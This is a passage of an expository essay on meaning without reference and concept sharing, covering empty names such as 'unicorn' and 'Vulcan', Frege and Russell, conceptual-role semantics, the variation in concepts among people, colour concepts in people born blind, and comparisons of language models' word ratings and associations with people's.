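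Logicians treat "if" similarly, by giving a rule for how the truth of "if P, then Q" depends on the truth of P and Q. Under the simplest rule, the sentence is false only when P is true and Q is false. This rule fits ordinary speech imperfectly, since it makes "if the moon is made of cheese, then Paris is in Spain" true, but it shows how a word can contribute to a sentence's meaning without standing for anything. Some ancient philosophers thought that certain words only combine others.

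### Ways of having no referent

"Unicorn" works in sentences much as "horse" does, so logicians cannot treat it as they treat "nothing". It names a fictional kind, and what counts as correct about unicorns depends on stories and pictures. "Phlogiston" comes from a failed attempt to describe the world. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that wood and metals released phlogiston when they burned, until Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen.

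The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier failed in a similar way when he postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. He had earlier used the same reasoning to infer an unseen planet from the orbit of Uranus, and observers then found Neptune. Vulcan did not exist, although his thoughts about it were much like his thoughts about Neptune.

Some things merely happen not to exist, while others could not exist. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the examples of an accordion the size of an aphid and a perpetual motion machine. Someone might one day build the accordion, but the machine would violate the laws of physics, and a round square would be a logical contradiction.

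It is less clear that the concepts of number and justice refer to nothing. Some philosophers believe that numbers exist outside space and time, in which case "seven" refers to something, though nobody could perceive it. Piantadosi and Hill list "justice" among the words with no discernible referent. But a judge who takes a bribe commits a real injustice, even though there is no object to point at. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that a treaty stays in force if the paper is destroyed, so the treaty is not the paper. Nobody gives up treaties as nonexistent, the way chemists gave up phlogiston.

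### Why reference cannot be the whole of meaning

The words "unicorn" and "phlogiston" differ in meaning, although neither applies to anything. A child who asks for a picture of a unicorn would not be satisfied with a picture of burning wood, which was once thought to release phlogiston. The meaning of a general word therefore cannot be just the set of things it applies to. If it were, both words would have the empty set as their meaning, and so would mean the same.

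One repair is to compare what words would apply to in every possible situation. Some possible situations might contain unicorns but no phlogiston, so "unicorn" and "phlogiston" would differ in meaning. But "round square" and "largest prime number" apply to nothing in any possible situation, so they would still mean the same thing. Saul Kripke also denied that any possible animal would be a unicorn, because the stories give too little detail to determine what kind of animal a unicorn is.

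The simple theory also makes it hard to say that there are no unicorns. If the word "unicorn" has a meaning only if unicorns exist, then the sentence "There are no unicorns" is meaningful only if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* describes the general puzzle that a true claim about an object seems to require the object to exist, even when the claim is that it doesn't.

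### Frege's sense and Russell's descriptions

Under Frege's distinction between sense and reference, "unicorn" and "phlogiston" differ in meaning because each word has its own sense, whether or not it refers to anything. Frege also denied that "exists" describes individual things. On his account, "there are no unicorns" means that nothing falls under the concept of a unicorn, so the sentence does not have to refer to a unicorn.

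Frege had more trouble with empty names. He held that a sentence containing one, such as a sentence about Odysseus coming ashore at Ithaca, expresses a thought but is neither true nor false. That seems wrong for "Vulcan does not exist", which is true. In an unpublished work of 1897, he called thoughts of this kind "mock thoughts". Gareth Evans took him to mean that they are not thoughts at all, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Frege still gave empty names a sense. The difference matters because if sentences with empty names express no real thoughts, sense cannot explain how Le Verrier could think about Vulcan.

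Russell tried to do without senses. In *Descriptions*, a chapter he published in 1919, he began with a man who says "I met a man" after meeting Jones. The statement is not about Jones, because the speaker could add "but it was not Jones" without contradicting himself, though he would be lying. No particular man enters into the statement, only the concept of a man. The same is true of "I met a unicorn", which Russell would analyse as

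∃*x* (Unicorn(*x*) ∧ Met(I, *x*)),

or "there is something that is a unicorn and that I met". This is false but perfectly meaningful, and the phrase "a unicorn" no longer appears as a unit that might name something. "There are no unicorns" becomes ¬∃*x* Unicorn(*x*), which has the same form as the line about Troy.

Phrases with "the" need a little more. "The unicorn in the garden is white" combines three claims:

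1. there is at least one unicorn in the garden;
2. there is at most one;
3. whatever is a unicorn in the garden is white.

The sentence is false because the first claim is false. For the same reason, Russell held that "the present King of France is the present King of France" is false, even though it looks like a truism. If a name is a shortened description, "Vulcan" might mean "the planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit". Quine's version turns the name itself into a predicate when no description is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonexistent Objects*, he rewrote "Pegasus doesn't exist" as "Nothing pegasizes".

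Russell's method handles denials of existence very well, but it handles other statements about nonexistent things less well. Under the usual logical reading of "all", "all unicorns have one horn" is true because there is no unicorn without one, but "all unicorns have two horns" is then true for the same reason. Crane (2011) argues that the central problem is how there can be truths about things that don't exist, when truths have to depend on how reality is, rather than how to deny that something exists. Russell would reply that the real things are people's thoughts, pictures and descriptions. That works for "unicorns have one horn in the stories", but it still needs an account of what makes a picture a picture of a unicorn.

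Whether a concept is empty can also depend on which description defines it. "Phlogiston" refers to smoke and hot gases if it means "whatever burning wood gives off", but to nothing if it means "the substance that all burning things lose and that makes them able to burn".

### Building unicorns, or finding them somewhere else

Most people would say that the concept of a unicorn came from combining a horse with a horn. Harnad's system could form the concept in the same way as its concept of a zebra, though it would never encounter a unicorn. This explains how people who have never seen a unicorn could recognise one.

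However, a horse with a horn glued to its forehead is not a unicorn, so combining "horse" and "horn" leaves out part of the concept. Medieval unicorns often had a goat's beard and cloven hooves, and their horns could purify water. Adding more concepts would help with these details, but "phlogiston" is difficult for a different reason. The words "substance", "release" and "burn" are familiar, but a chemist understood phlogiston mainly by knowing how it was supposed to explain burning, rusting and breathing together. The method also needs words such as "and" and "not" to combine concepts, and these words cannot be built from things that exist.

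Alexius Meinong argued that because people can make true statements about the golden mountain and the round square, there are such objects, though they do not exist. On this view, "unicorn" also refers to something. Russell thought that this showed a poor sense of reality, and wrote that logic "must no more admit a unicorn than zoology can". Meinong's view makes "unicorns have one horn" easy to explain, but its supporters have to distinguish "there are unicorns" from "unicorns exist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Quine and Lewis, among others, reject any such distinction.

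Other philosophers say that fictional things exist as abstract objects, which people create by telling stories, much as they create treaties by signing them. On this view, people who talk about the unicorn of legend refer to something that storytellers made. But an abstract object has no horn, so "has one horn" must mean something like "has one horn according to the stories". The view is also less natural for Vulcan, because Le Verrier was trying to find a planet and didn't intend to create anything.

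### Piantadosi and Hill's argument from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill hold that conceptual role supplies most of a concept's meaning. If they are right, "unicorn" gets its meaning from its links to "horse", "horn", "legend" and "doesn't exist", and "phlogiston" means something different because it has other links.

They argue that reference does not settle the meaning of ordinary words either. Postage stamps could be made of glass or be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents instead of paper. Nobody considered all of these when learning the word, yet people can see that they would be stamps. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Another example, from Ned Block, is the physical law *f* = *ma*. It does not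 quite define force, mass or acceleration, but it connects all three, and people can reason with it even if they are vague about what mass ultimately is.

If meaning consists in such relations, researchers have to examine how a system's internal states relate to each other to find out whether it has meanings. Its training data and architecture do not settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill expect a model to learn some of the right relations from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

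Piantadosi and Hill also cite a mathematical result about reconstructing a system's behaviour from repeated measurements of one quantity. Someone who records only the position of a pendulum can work out its speed from successive positions, and so recover both numbers that describe its motion. The general method replaces each measurement *x*(*t*) with a list such as (*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − *d*), *x*(*t* − 2*d*)), where *d* is a fixed delay, and the lists can trace out the shape of the whole system's behaviour. Nobody has proved that text is a rich enough record of human thought for this to work. Piantadosi and Hill use the result more modestly, to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text.

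Some of their evidence comes from AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs. This is good evidence that a network can infer things missing from its data, but not that it has a concept of zinc. They also cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained only on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour. This finding bears more directly on their view than the many tasks they list where models succeed, because it concerns relations inside the model.

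The conceptual-role account fits logical words best. Piantadosi and Hill describe Church encoding, which reproduces the behaviour of one system inside another. Suppose TRUE is a rule that takes two items and returns the first, and FALSE is a rule that returns the second. AND can then be defined as "given *p* and *q*, apply *p* to *q* and FALSE". If *p* is TRUE, the result is *q*, and if *p* is FALSE, the result is FALSE, which is how "and" should behave. A network that learned rules with these effects would have something that works as "and", without anything in the world for it to refer to.

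But even here, the relations among symbols don't fully determine what the symbols mean. Take two values, A and B, and an operation that gives A when both inputs are A, and B otherwise. The operation is "and" if A is truth, and "or" if A is falsehood. The relations are identical in both cases, as they were when the names of the tomato and the lime were swapped. To decide between "and" and "or", an interpreter has to know which value leads the system to assert a sentence or act on it. A chatbot's yes and no answers provide some evidence of this, so the missing connection is small, but it goes beyond the relations among the symbols.

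Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they accept that a machine with humanlike perception and agency might have richer concepts. They also say that chemists revised what "water" refers to when they discovered its composition. Putnam denied that the reference changed. If he was right, conceptual role does not determine reference even when there is something to refer to.

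### Do empty concepts borrow their content?

Some concepts refer to nothing, but it does not follow that all of a thinker's concepts could. A chart that shows a nonexistent island can still be useful to sailors, but only because most of the coastline is in the right place. Likewise, "unicorn" might have meaning only because horses and horns are familiar. If so, a model trained only on text would lack this source of meaning, because it has no experience of horses either.

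*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even inferentialism, the view that a sentence's meaning lies in the inferences it supports, needs some interaction with the world. Sentences such as "this is a cat" have to link perception to language, and others have to link language to action. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the proposal that conceptual roles could give a model's words their meaning.

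The objection is convincing for what a unicorn looks like. Someone who has seen horses can imagine one, while a system with no visual information has only descriptions made of further descriptions, which is the symbol grounding problem. The objection is less convincing for phlogiston. Its supporters and the supporters of oxygen saw the same flames and weighed the same metals. Their concepts differed because of what they thought was entering or leaving the metal and what they inferred from that, not because of their experience of burning.

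Learning the concept "prime number" takes very little experience of the world. A child can learn to tell primes from other numbers by arranging pebbles. Twelve pebbles make a rectangle of three rows of four, while seven make only a single row. Any countable things would do as well, including the words and sentences in a text. "Justice" seems to require more experience, since people learn it partly by being cheated and resenting it. It is an open question how far a model could make up for lacking that experience by reading about millions of grievances.

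Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's word "horse" refers to horses through the people who wrote about them. If so, a defender of text-trained models can also answer that "unicorn" can borrow meaning from "horse" in the model as it does in a person. The model would still lack the visual part of the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises a reply to the sceptics by Pavlick, who thinks researchers should study a model's representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

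### Sameness without a shared object

Joan and John disagree about how mushrooms reproduce, but they are both thinking about mushrooms, and a microscope could show who is right. If they disagree about whether unicorns have cloven hooves, they can only consult stories and pictures, which may conflict. Two empty concepts have no object in common, so if they are the same, it might be because they have the same role or the same history.

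If people on a distant planet who had never heard of Earth told stories about a one-horned horse whose horn purifies water, it would seem natural to say that they had the concept of a unicorn. But if one of their authors invented a detective exactly like Sherlock Holmes, many people would deny that he was the same character, because Arthur Conan Doyle had no part in creating him. If their mathematicians studied numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves, they would have the concept of a prime number, whatever its history. So history seems to matter a great deal for fictional individuals, while for mathematical concepts the role is enough. Phlogiston is harder to place, partly because it is unclear how far its role can be translated into the chemistry of oxygen.

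This is a reason to expect a machine to match people more easily on "prime number" than on "red". A whole number greater than 1 is prime if its only positive whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. Anyone who accepts this definition and calculates correctly must agree that 97 is prime and that 91, which is 7 × 13, is not. What counts as red depends on human eyes, and a description can convey only part of how red looks.

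The advantage concerns the role people aim at when they reason about primes. A model might recite the definition and still call 91 prime, as many people do. Kripke's sceptic could also ask what fact makes its concept that of a prime number rather than one that differs only for numbers too large to test. People's number concepts also include more than definitions. In one well-known experiment, people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although they knew that both are odd. A machine that followed the definition perfectly and had no such preferences would have a correct concept of an odd number, but not exactly the one people have.

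"Justice" has no agreed definition, and there is no object that could settle disagreements about it. A model can read what judges, prisoners, philosophers and children have written about justice, but these writers do not all draw the same inferences from "that was unjust", so a model that closely matched one would have to differ from another. Experiments in 2026 compared people with models on abstract nouns.

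## How far people share concepts with one another

People also disagree about words much more ordinary than "justice". In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. It chose vegetable because it thought the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words, not the botanical one. A machine that called a tomato a fruit would agree with botanists but not with the court. It would be unfair to demand that a machine match "the" human concept of something if people have several.

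### Counting variants of a concept

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about ten animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others from the same set, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. The nine others make 36 pairs, and everyone judged each pair twice. People repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so most of them were not guessing.

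The researchers then grouped people who had the same target by how similar their answers were, without fixing the number of groups in advance. A single group would be simple but would not explain why people answered differently, while a separate group for each person would fit every answer and explain nothing. To balance simplicity against fit, they used a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, which treats people as customers entering a restaurant one at a time and groups as tables. The more people already sit at a table, the more likely the next customer is to join it. With Marti and colleagues' setting, the tenth customer has a one in ten chance of starting a new table, before the answers are taken into account.

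The method then adjusts these odds using people's answers. It assumes that two people at the same table agree on a question 88% of the time, as often as one person agrees with himself, and that people at different tables agree half the time. Each agreement between two people therefore multiplies the odds that they belong at the same table by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.8, and each disagreement divides those odds by 0.5/0.12, or about 4. With only two people in the sample, the method would favour putting them together if they agreed on at least 26 of the 36 questions.

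With up to 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. A sample of this size probably misses some variants, just as a birdwatcher misses some species on a single walk. If she sees many species only once, there are probably others that she has not seen at all. Ecologists have turned this idea into a formula for the total number of species, and Marti and colleagues applied it to concepts. Its basic form is

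*S* = *S*<sub>obs</sub> + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>),

where *S*<sub>obs</sub> is the number of groups in the sample, *n* is the number of people, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of groups with one member and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into 10 groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds 0.99 × 16/4, or about 4, so the estimate is 14 variants. The version that Marti and colleagues used also takes account of groups with three and four members. It gave estimates of up to 50 variants for some words.

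They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants, although the sample contained only about five groups for some animals. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for animals and a 13% to 33% chance for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. Sorting these answers gave 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, close to the first result even though the questions were quite different.

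Careless participants can inflate the estimate, and Marti and colleagues excluded nobody. In the example with 100 people, moving two from large groups into single-person groups would raise the estimate from 14 to about 21. Someone who clicked at random might well end up in a single-person group, because the method assumes the same average rate of inconsistency for everyone. Bosten and Franklin (2025) raise a similar worry in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, arguing that noisier answers from younger children could explain the apparent changes with age in a study of children's colour judgements.

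Marti and colleagues also report that reliability between people averaged 50%, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But reliability was as low as 33% for some words. On questions with two options, about half of all pairs agree even when the population is evenly divided, so the figure must measure something other than simple agreement.

Their finding about people's expectations is more secure, since it doesn't depend on the sorting. On every question, each person guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The guesses averaged about two thirds whether almost nobody or as many as 80% agreed, and rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave. Most people whose answer was extremely rare still thought they were in the majority.

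### Differences of concept and differences of belief

This experiment groups people who answer alike, but people can answer differently for reasons that have little to do with their concepts. Asked whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, one person may think of feathers and eggs and another of swimming in cold seas, though both could know exactly the same facts about all three animals. Repeating the question doesn't rule this out, because each person will probably interpret it the same way again.

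The feature questions have a different problem, which is that people who answer them differently may still share a concept. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. That may be a difference of taste or, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge, a difference in what people mean by "graceful". If Joan and John can share the concept of a mushroom while disagreeing about its seeds, then people who disagree about whether seals are graceful can share the concept of a seal.

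Even philosophers who count beliefs as part of a concept think some beliefs matter more than others, but the sorting method counts every question equally. If someone thought seals were fish, most people would see this as a bigger difference than any number of disagreements about whether seals are graceful.

In experiments in the 1970s, William Labov tested which containers people called cups and which they called bowls. He varied the containers' width, depth and contents, and found that people differed over when a cup became a bowl. They disagreed much more about unusual shapes than typical ones. Two people with different boundaries for "cup" might therefore go years without noticing the difference, because most cups they see are ordinary.

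People whose concepts differ can also give the same answers. When the psychologist Dedre Gentner asked how a cloud is like a sponge, young children tended to answer that both are soft and fluffy, while adults tended to answer that both hold water and release it later. If asked only whether clouds resemble sponges, a child and an adult would both say yes. Marti and colleagues' count of variants could therefore be too high, because it includes differences of belief, or too low, because their 36 questions miss differences like this one.

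### Talking without agreeing

Many psychologists think people in the same community develop similar concepts because they grow up in similar surroundings and correct each other's use of words. They usually add that this similarity makes communication possible. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, accept that people communicate but doubt that they need similar concepts to do so.

Kabbach and Herbelot use an example about dogs from Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott. One woman has only met dogs the size of a chihuahua, and her new acquaintance has only met dogs the size of a German shepherd. They tell each other that they like dogs and that each has one at home. The conversation succeeds, although each imagines a kind of dog the other has never seen. Kabbach and Herbelot say the two people's concepts are compatible without agreeing. The difference would start to matter if one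 of them offered to look after the other's dog in a tiny flat.

Kabbach and Herbelot then tested this idea on computer models of word meaning rather than live speakers. To represent differences in speakers' backgrounds, they built each model from a different collection of text, such as papers on computational linguistics or samples of Wikipedia. They divided each model into components, ordered from broad patterns of English to peculiarities of one collection. They rotated and rescaled a set of components from one model to fit the corresponding set from another, and measured the remaining mismatch.

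The fit was best for the broadest patterns, which were much the same in both models. It worsened as the components became less alike, but improved again once they had almost nothing in common. Kabbach and Herbelot took this improvement as a sign of compatibility. It nearly vanished when they left out words that occurred in only one of the two collections, so they concluded that the unique parts of people's experience can help them to coordinate. A more mundane explanation is that components built around words from only one collection contain little information about the words that both share, so there is little to mismatch. The models support Kabbach and Herbelot's view less well than the story about the dogs does.

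### Names for unfamiliar shapes

In some experiments, people have to talk about things that have no agreed names. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, paired people online and showed both partners the same twelve tangrams, which are silhouettes made of simple geometric shapes. One partner, the director, saw which tangram was the target and described it in a chat box. The other, the matcher, tried to click on it. Every tangram was the target once in each of six rounds, and the main analysis used data from 83 pairs.

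People often describe the same tangram in very different ways, according to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026). Even so, ordinary words were enough for matchers to choose correctly almost 80% of the time in the first round, whereas guessing would have succeeded about 8% of the time.

Descriptions then became much shorter. In a study from 1964, a long phrase about an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand shrank to "martini". Directors in the 2019 experiment shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake. Three quarters of the matchers sent at least one message in the first round, often a question, but only 4% did so in the last. Words a director had first used for just one tangram were more likely to last until the final round than words picked at random from the description.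 By the end, each pair had settled on its own names without ever discussing a code, and other pairs succeeded just as well with different names.

Such agreements are quite local. *From partners to populations* (2021) reviews evidence that people do not necessarily carry the names they agreed on with one partner over to a new one. Partners also depend on being able to ask questions and see mistakes. A computer that accepted only one particular command could not ask people what they meant, and Kabbach and Herbelot cite a 1980s study in which two people choosing words for computer functions picked the same word only 7% to 18% of the time.

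Two partners can agree on a name for a tangram without seeing the figure in the same way. A matcher can learn that "ghost" goes with the figure with the pointed top without seeing a ghost in it. If partners learned only arbitrary labels, their agreement should not help them with shapes they had never discussed. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports a test that compared partners before and after they practised together and included new tangrams that varied in their similarity to the old ones. The conventions did extend to new shapes, which suggests that the partners had come to agree, at least in part, on how to look at tangrams. Shared concepts may therefore sometimes result from successful communication instead of being needed for it.

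### What gestures add

The partners in the 2019 experiment typed their messages, so they could not gesture. Gestures sometimes reveal things that speech leaves out. R. Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow (1986) studied children who thought that pouring water into a container of another shape changed its amount. When explaining their answers, some of them talked about the height of the containers while their hands showed the width. Someone who read only a transcript would have concluded that these children had not noticed the width. They gained more from later teaching than children whose words and gestures matched.

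Gestures are hard to interpret without speech. Robert Krauss and his colleagues (1991) showed people silent clips of gestures and asked which words the speaker had used with them. The viewers did better than chance but made many mistakes. Two hands held apart could show the width of a glass or the length of a fish, and Quine raised a similar problem about pointing. Gestures give an observer more evidence about a person's concepts, but this is still evidence from behaviour.

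Iverson and Goldin-Meadow (1998) found that people blind from birth gesture when they talk, even when they know the listener is also blind. Gesture may therefore come partly from how people think and speak, and not just from copying others.

### Colour without sight

Colour is a useful test of how far people can share concepts without sharing the experience that goes with them. Marmor (1978) asked 16 college students who were blind from birth to judge how similar colour names were. Their judgements roughly reproduced the usual colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Marmor also describes earlier results in which blind people's judgements formed only two clusters, warm colours and cool colours, and varied widely from person to person.

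*Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* reports less agreement between blind and sighted people. Participants ranked all pairs of nine colour names by similarity, and every totally blind participant's rankings fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. Both findings can be true, because a pattern recovered from a whole group may not describe any one member accurately. Blind people seem to know the rough order of the colours but not all the distances between them.

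Blind people also know how people use colour words. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate how natural comparisons sounded. It is natural to call one red fruit redder than another, but less natural to call it redder than a blue one. Both groups made this distinction, though the similarity of the colours affected sighted people's ratings more. In another study, by Armin Saysani and colleagues (2021), blind people placed colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe much as sighted people did.

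Kim and colleagues found that blind people understand colour much as sighted people do but know less about the colours of particular things. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana or "red" as the colour of a stop sign. But both groups judged that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, because the colour of a stop sign has a purpose. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them.

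Blind and sighted people also agree only partly about what animals look like. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites work in which both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The two groups disagreed most about the animals' colours, although sighted people find colour easy to put into words. Blind people seem to work out much of what they know about appearance from other facts, such as what kind of animal something is. If they simply memorised descriptions, colour should have been one of the things they knew best.

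Barratt, who summarised the colour study for the British Psychological Society, writes that the blind participants almost certainly learned this from language. If so, language can pass on a general theory of colour better than the colours of particular things. This makes sense because people rarely mention that bananas are yellow, while someone who understands why stop signs are all one colour can apply the explanation to many other objects.

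These studies are strong evidence that a person can have a rich concept of a property without perceiving it, but weaker evidence about models trained only on text. People born blind have peeled bananas, learned from touch that things of one kind tend to resemble each other, and grown up among speakers who answered their questions. Colour may be the only one of a banana's properties they have not perceived, whereas a text-trained model has perceived none of them.

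The studies also limit what we can infer from matching judgements. A blind person may arrange colour names much as a sighted person does without ever having seen a colour. Bosten and Franklin doubt that similarity judgements can reveal much about colour experience even in sighted people. *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019) reports that blind people represent "red" in the same brain region as abstract concepts such as "justice", while sighted people represent the two in different regions. This suggests that "red" is a different kind of concept for blind people, though we cannot tell what a concept's content is from where the brain represents it.

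### A fair test for a machine

If strict sameness is the test for sharing a concept, it must apply to people as well as machines. Suppose a man denies that a machine has the concept of a finch because its similarity judgements differ from his. If such differences make two concepts distinct, then by Marti and colleagues' figures many of his neighbours do not share his concept either. He could reply that he and his neighbours have strictly the same concept, because they are all thinking about finches, and differ only in their beliefs. But then the machine's judgements might also show only a difference of belief, and he would need another objection, such as that nothing in the machine refers to finches.

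A fairer standard would account for how much people vary. Rane and colleagues propose measuring how much understanding people typically share when they interact, and requiring at least that much of an AI system. If most people think of a red, sweet apple and many others think of a green one, a machine could reasonably do either. In the finch experiment, researchers could add a machine's 36 answers to the human ones and see whether the method grouped the machine with people or on its own.

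A result outside the human range would not necessarily mean that a concept was missing. All the blind participants who ranked the nine colour names gave results outside the range for people with normal colour vision, but hardly anyone would say that they lacked the concept of red. Their concept of red probably corresponds to a sighted person's, since none of their other colour concepts is a better match.

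Defenders of a stricter test for machines can reply that people have more in common than the answers they give. Kabbach and Herbelot quote the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that people acquire similar concepts, even across cultures, because they have similar bodies and brains, live in similar places and coordinate with each other. Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, find some support for this in dictionaries of 61 languages. The word for heart can also mean "centre" in 13 of the languages, and the word for head can mean "top part" in 18. Liang, Xu and Ran attribute such patterns to universal human experiences. The support is modest, because most of the dictionaries lacked these meanings and languages can borrow meanings from one another. A model could also learn from text alone that "heart" sometimes means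 "centre".

The appeal to shared bodies is more convincing as a reason to expect people to agree in cases nobody has tested. If two people agree on 30 of the 36 questions about finches, each can expect the other to recognise a finch on a garden fence and to hold an injured one gently, because they have similar eyes and hands and learned the word in similar ways. Thirty matching answers from a language model do not justify the same expectations, because it might have produced them by a very different process. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence from the model, such as answers to a wider range of questions or measurements of its internal states, before concluding that it shares the concept, although what counts as sharing the concept stays the same.

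The argument from shared bodies is also stronger for some concepts than for others. Having similar eyes gives us good reason to expect a sighted stranger to group colours roughly as we do, but little reason to expect her to agree about which politicians are alike. The people who wrongly expected two thirds of others to agree with them made much the same assumption as this argument does.

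## Behavioural comparisons of people and language models

Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words, for example on how exciting a word is or how strongly they experience the thing it names through smell. In other experiments, people list whatever a word makes them think of. Researchers can give a language model much the same instructions and compare its answers with people's. How closely the answers match depends heavily on the task. A model can rate how emotional "grief" is much as people do and still list very different associations for the word.

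Most of these comparisons use a correlation, a number that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, 0 if there is no such pattern, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Scores can be highly correlated without being equal. For example, the readings of a thermometer that is always five degrees too high correlate perfectly with those of an accurate one.

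### Ratings of feelings, senses and movements

A model trained on text has never smelled a rose, so the senses are a natural place to look for differences between its concepts and a person's. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Each model rated the words four times on 18 features. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, are not about a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or the foot.

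*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness each correlated with people's average ratings at more than 0.90. For actions with the foot or leg, the correlations were only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each run of a model with each person, and people with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model resembled people less than people resembled each other.

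| Model | Seven non-sensory features | Six senses | Five parts of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing one feature at a time can miss how features combine in a concept. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated the distance between every pair of words across all the features of one kind, and compared the models' distances with people's. For the OpenAI models, the match between models and people was only about 0.02 worse for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 worse for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 worse for both. The evidence that models lack people's sensory concepts therefore depends on the models and measure chosen,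 while the weakness on movement is more consistent.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, did better than the text-only models on features related to vision. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, which fits the idea that training on images helps. But OpenAI had published little about how the two models differed, so some other change might explain the improvement, and GPT-4 also improved on the foot and leg features, which have less to do with vision. Even with training on images, Gemini did not reach the human standard for any of the senses.

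The instructions complicate the comparison. For excitement, Xu and colleagues asked the models how arousing "human beings think each word is". This is a question about people, which a model could answer well from what they have written about themselves, just as a woman born blind could predict how vivid sighted people find the word "ruby". For movement, the problem may be that the models did not receive all the instructions people did. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left ratings of body parts out of its comparison because people's instructions included pictures of the body parts, which text-only models cannot use.

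Further training can also change the result. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which training models on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved their performance. If the improvement extends to words outside the training set, the models must already have had some relevant information about those words, because a model can't learn how strongly "pasta" smells from a rating for "rose". The original mismatch would then be partly due to how the models converted what they had learned into a number from 0 to 5.

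### Listing what comes to mind

A rating task specifies which feature to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested what models produce when no feature is specified. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four "associations/situations/properties" for each, as spontaneously as possible. The prompt gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026, as well as much smaller ones. Each model went through the list about ten times.

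Chlapanis and colleagues compared the models with people in a 2018 study, who gave properties that fell into four categories. In the example, "hug" is sensorimotor, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state or emotion, and "sun" is a verbal association. One of the 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted all the models' properties, including its own, into these categories. The researchers then calculated the share of each word's properties in each category.

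For each category, they correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. Suppose 20% of the properties people give for "grief" are sensorimotor, 50% for "rescue" and 10% for "theory". A model with shares of 10%, 25% and 5% would score a perfect 1, despite producing half as many sensorimotor properties. If its shares were 50%, 10% and 20%, it would produce as many as people do overall but score −0.5, because it would give them for the wrong words.

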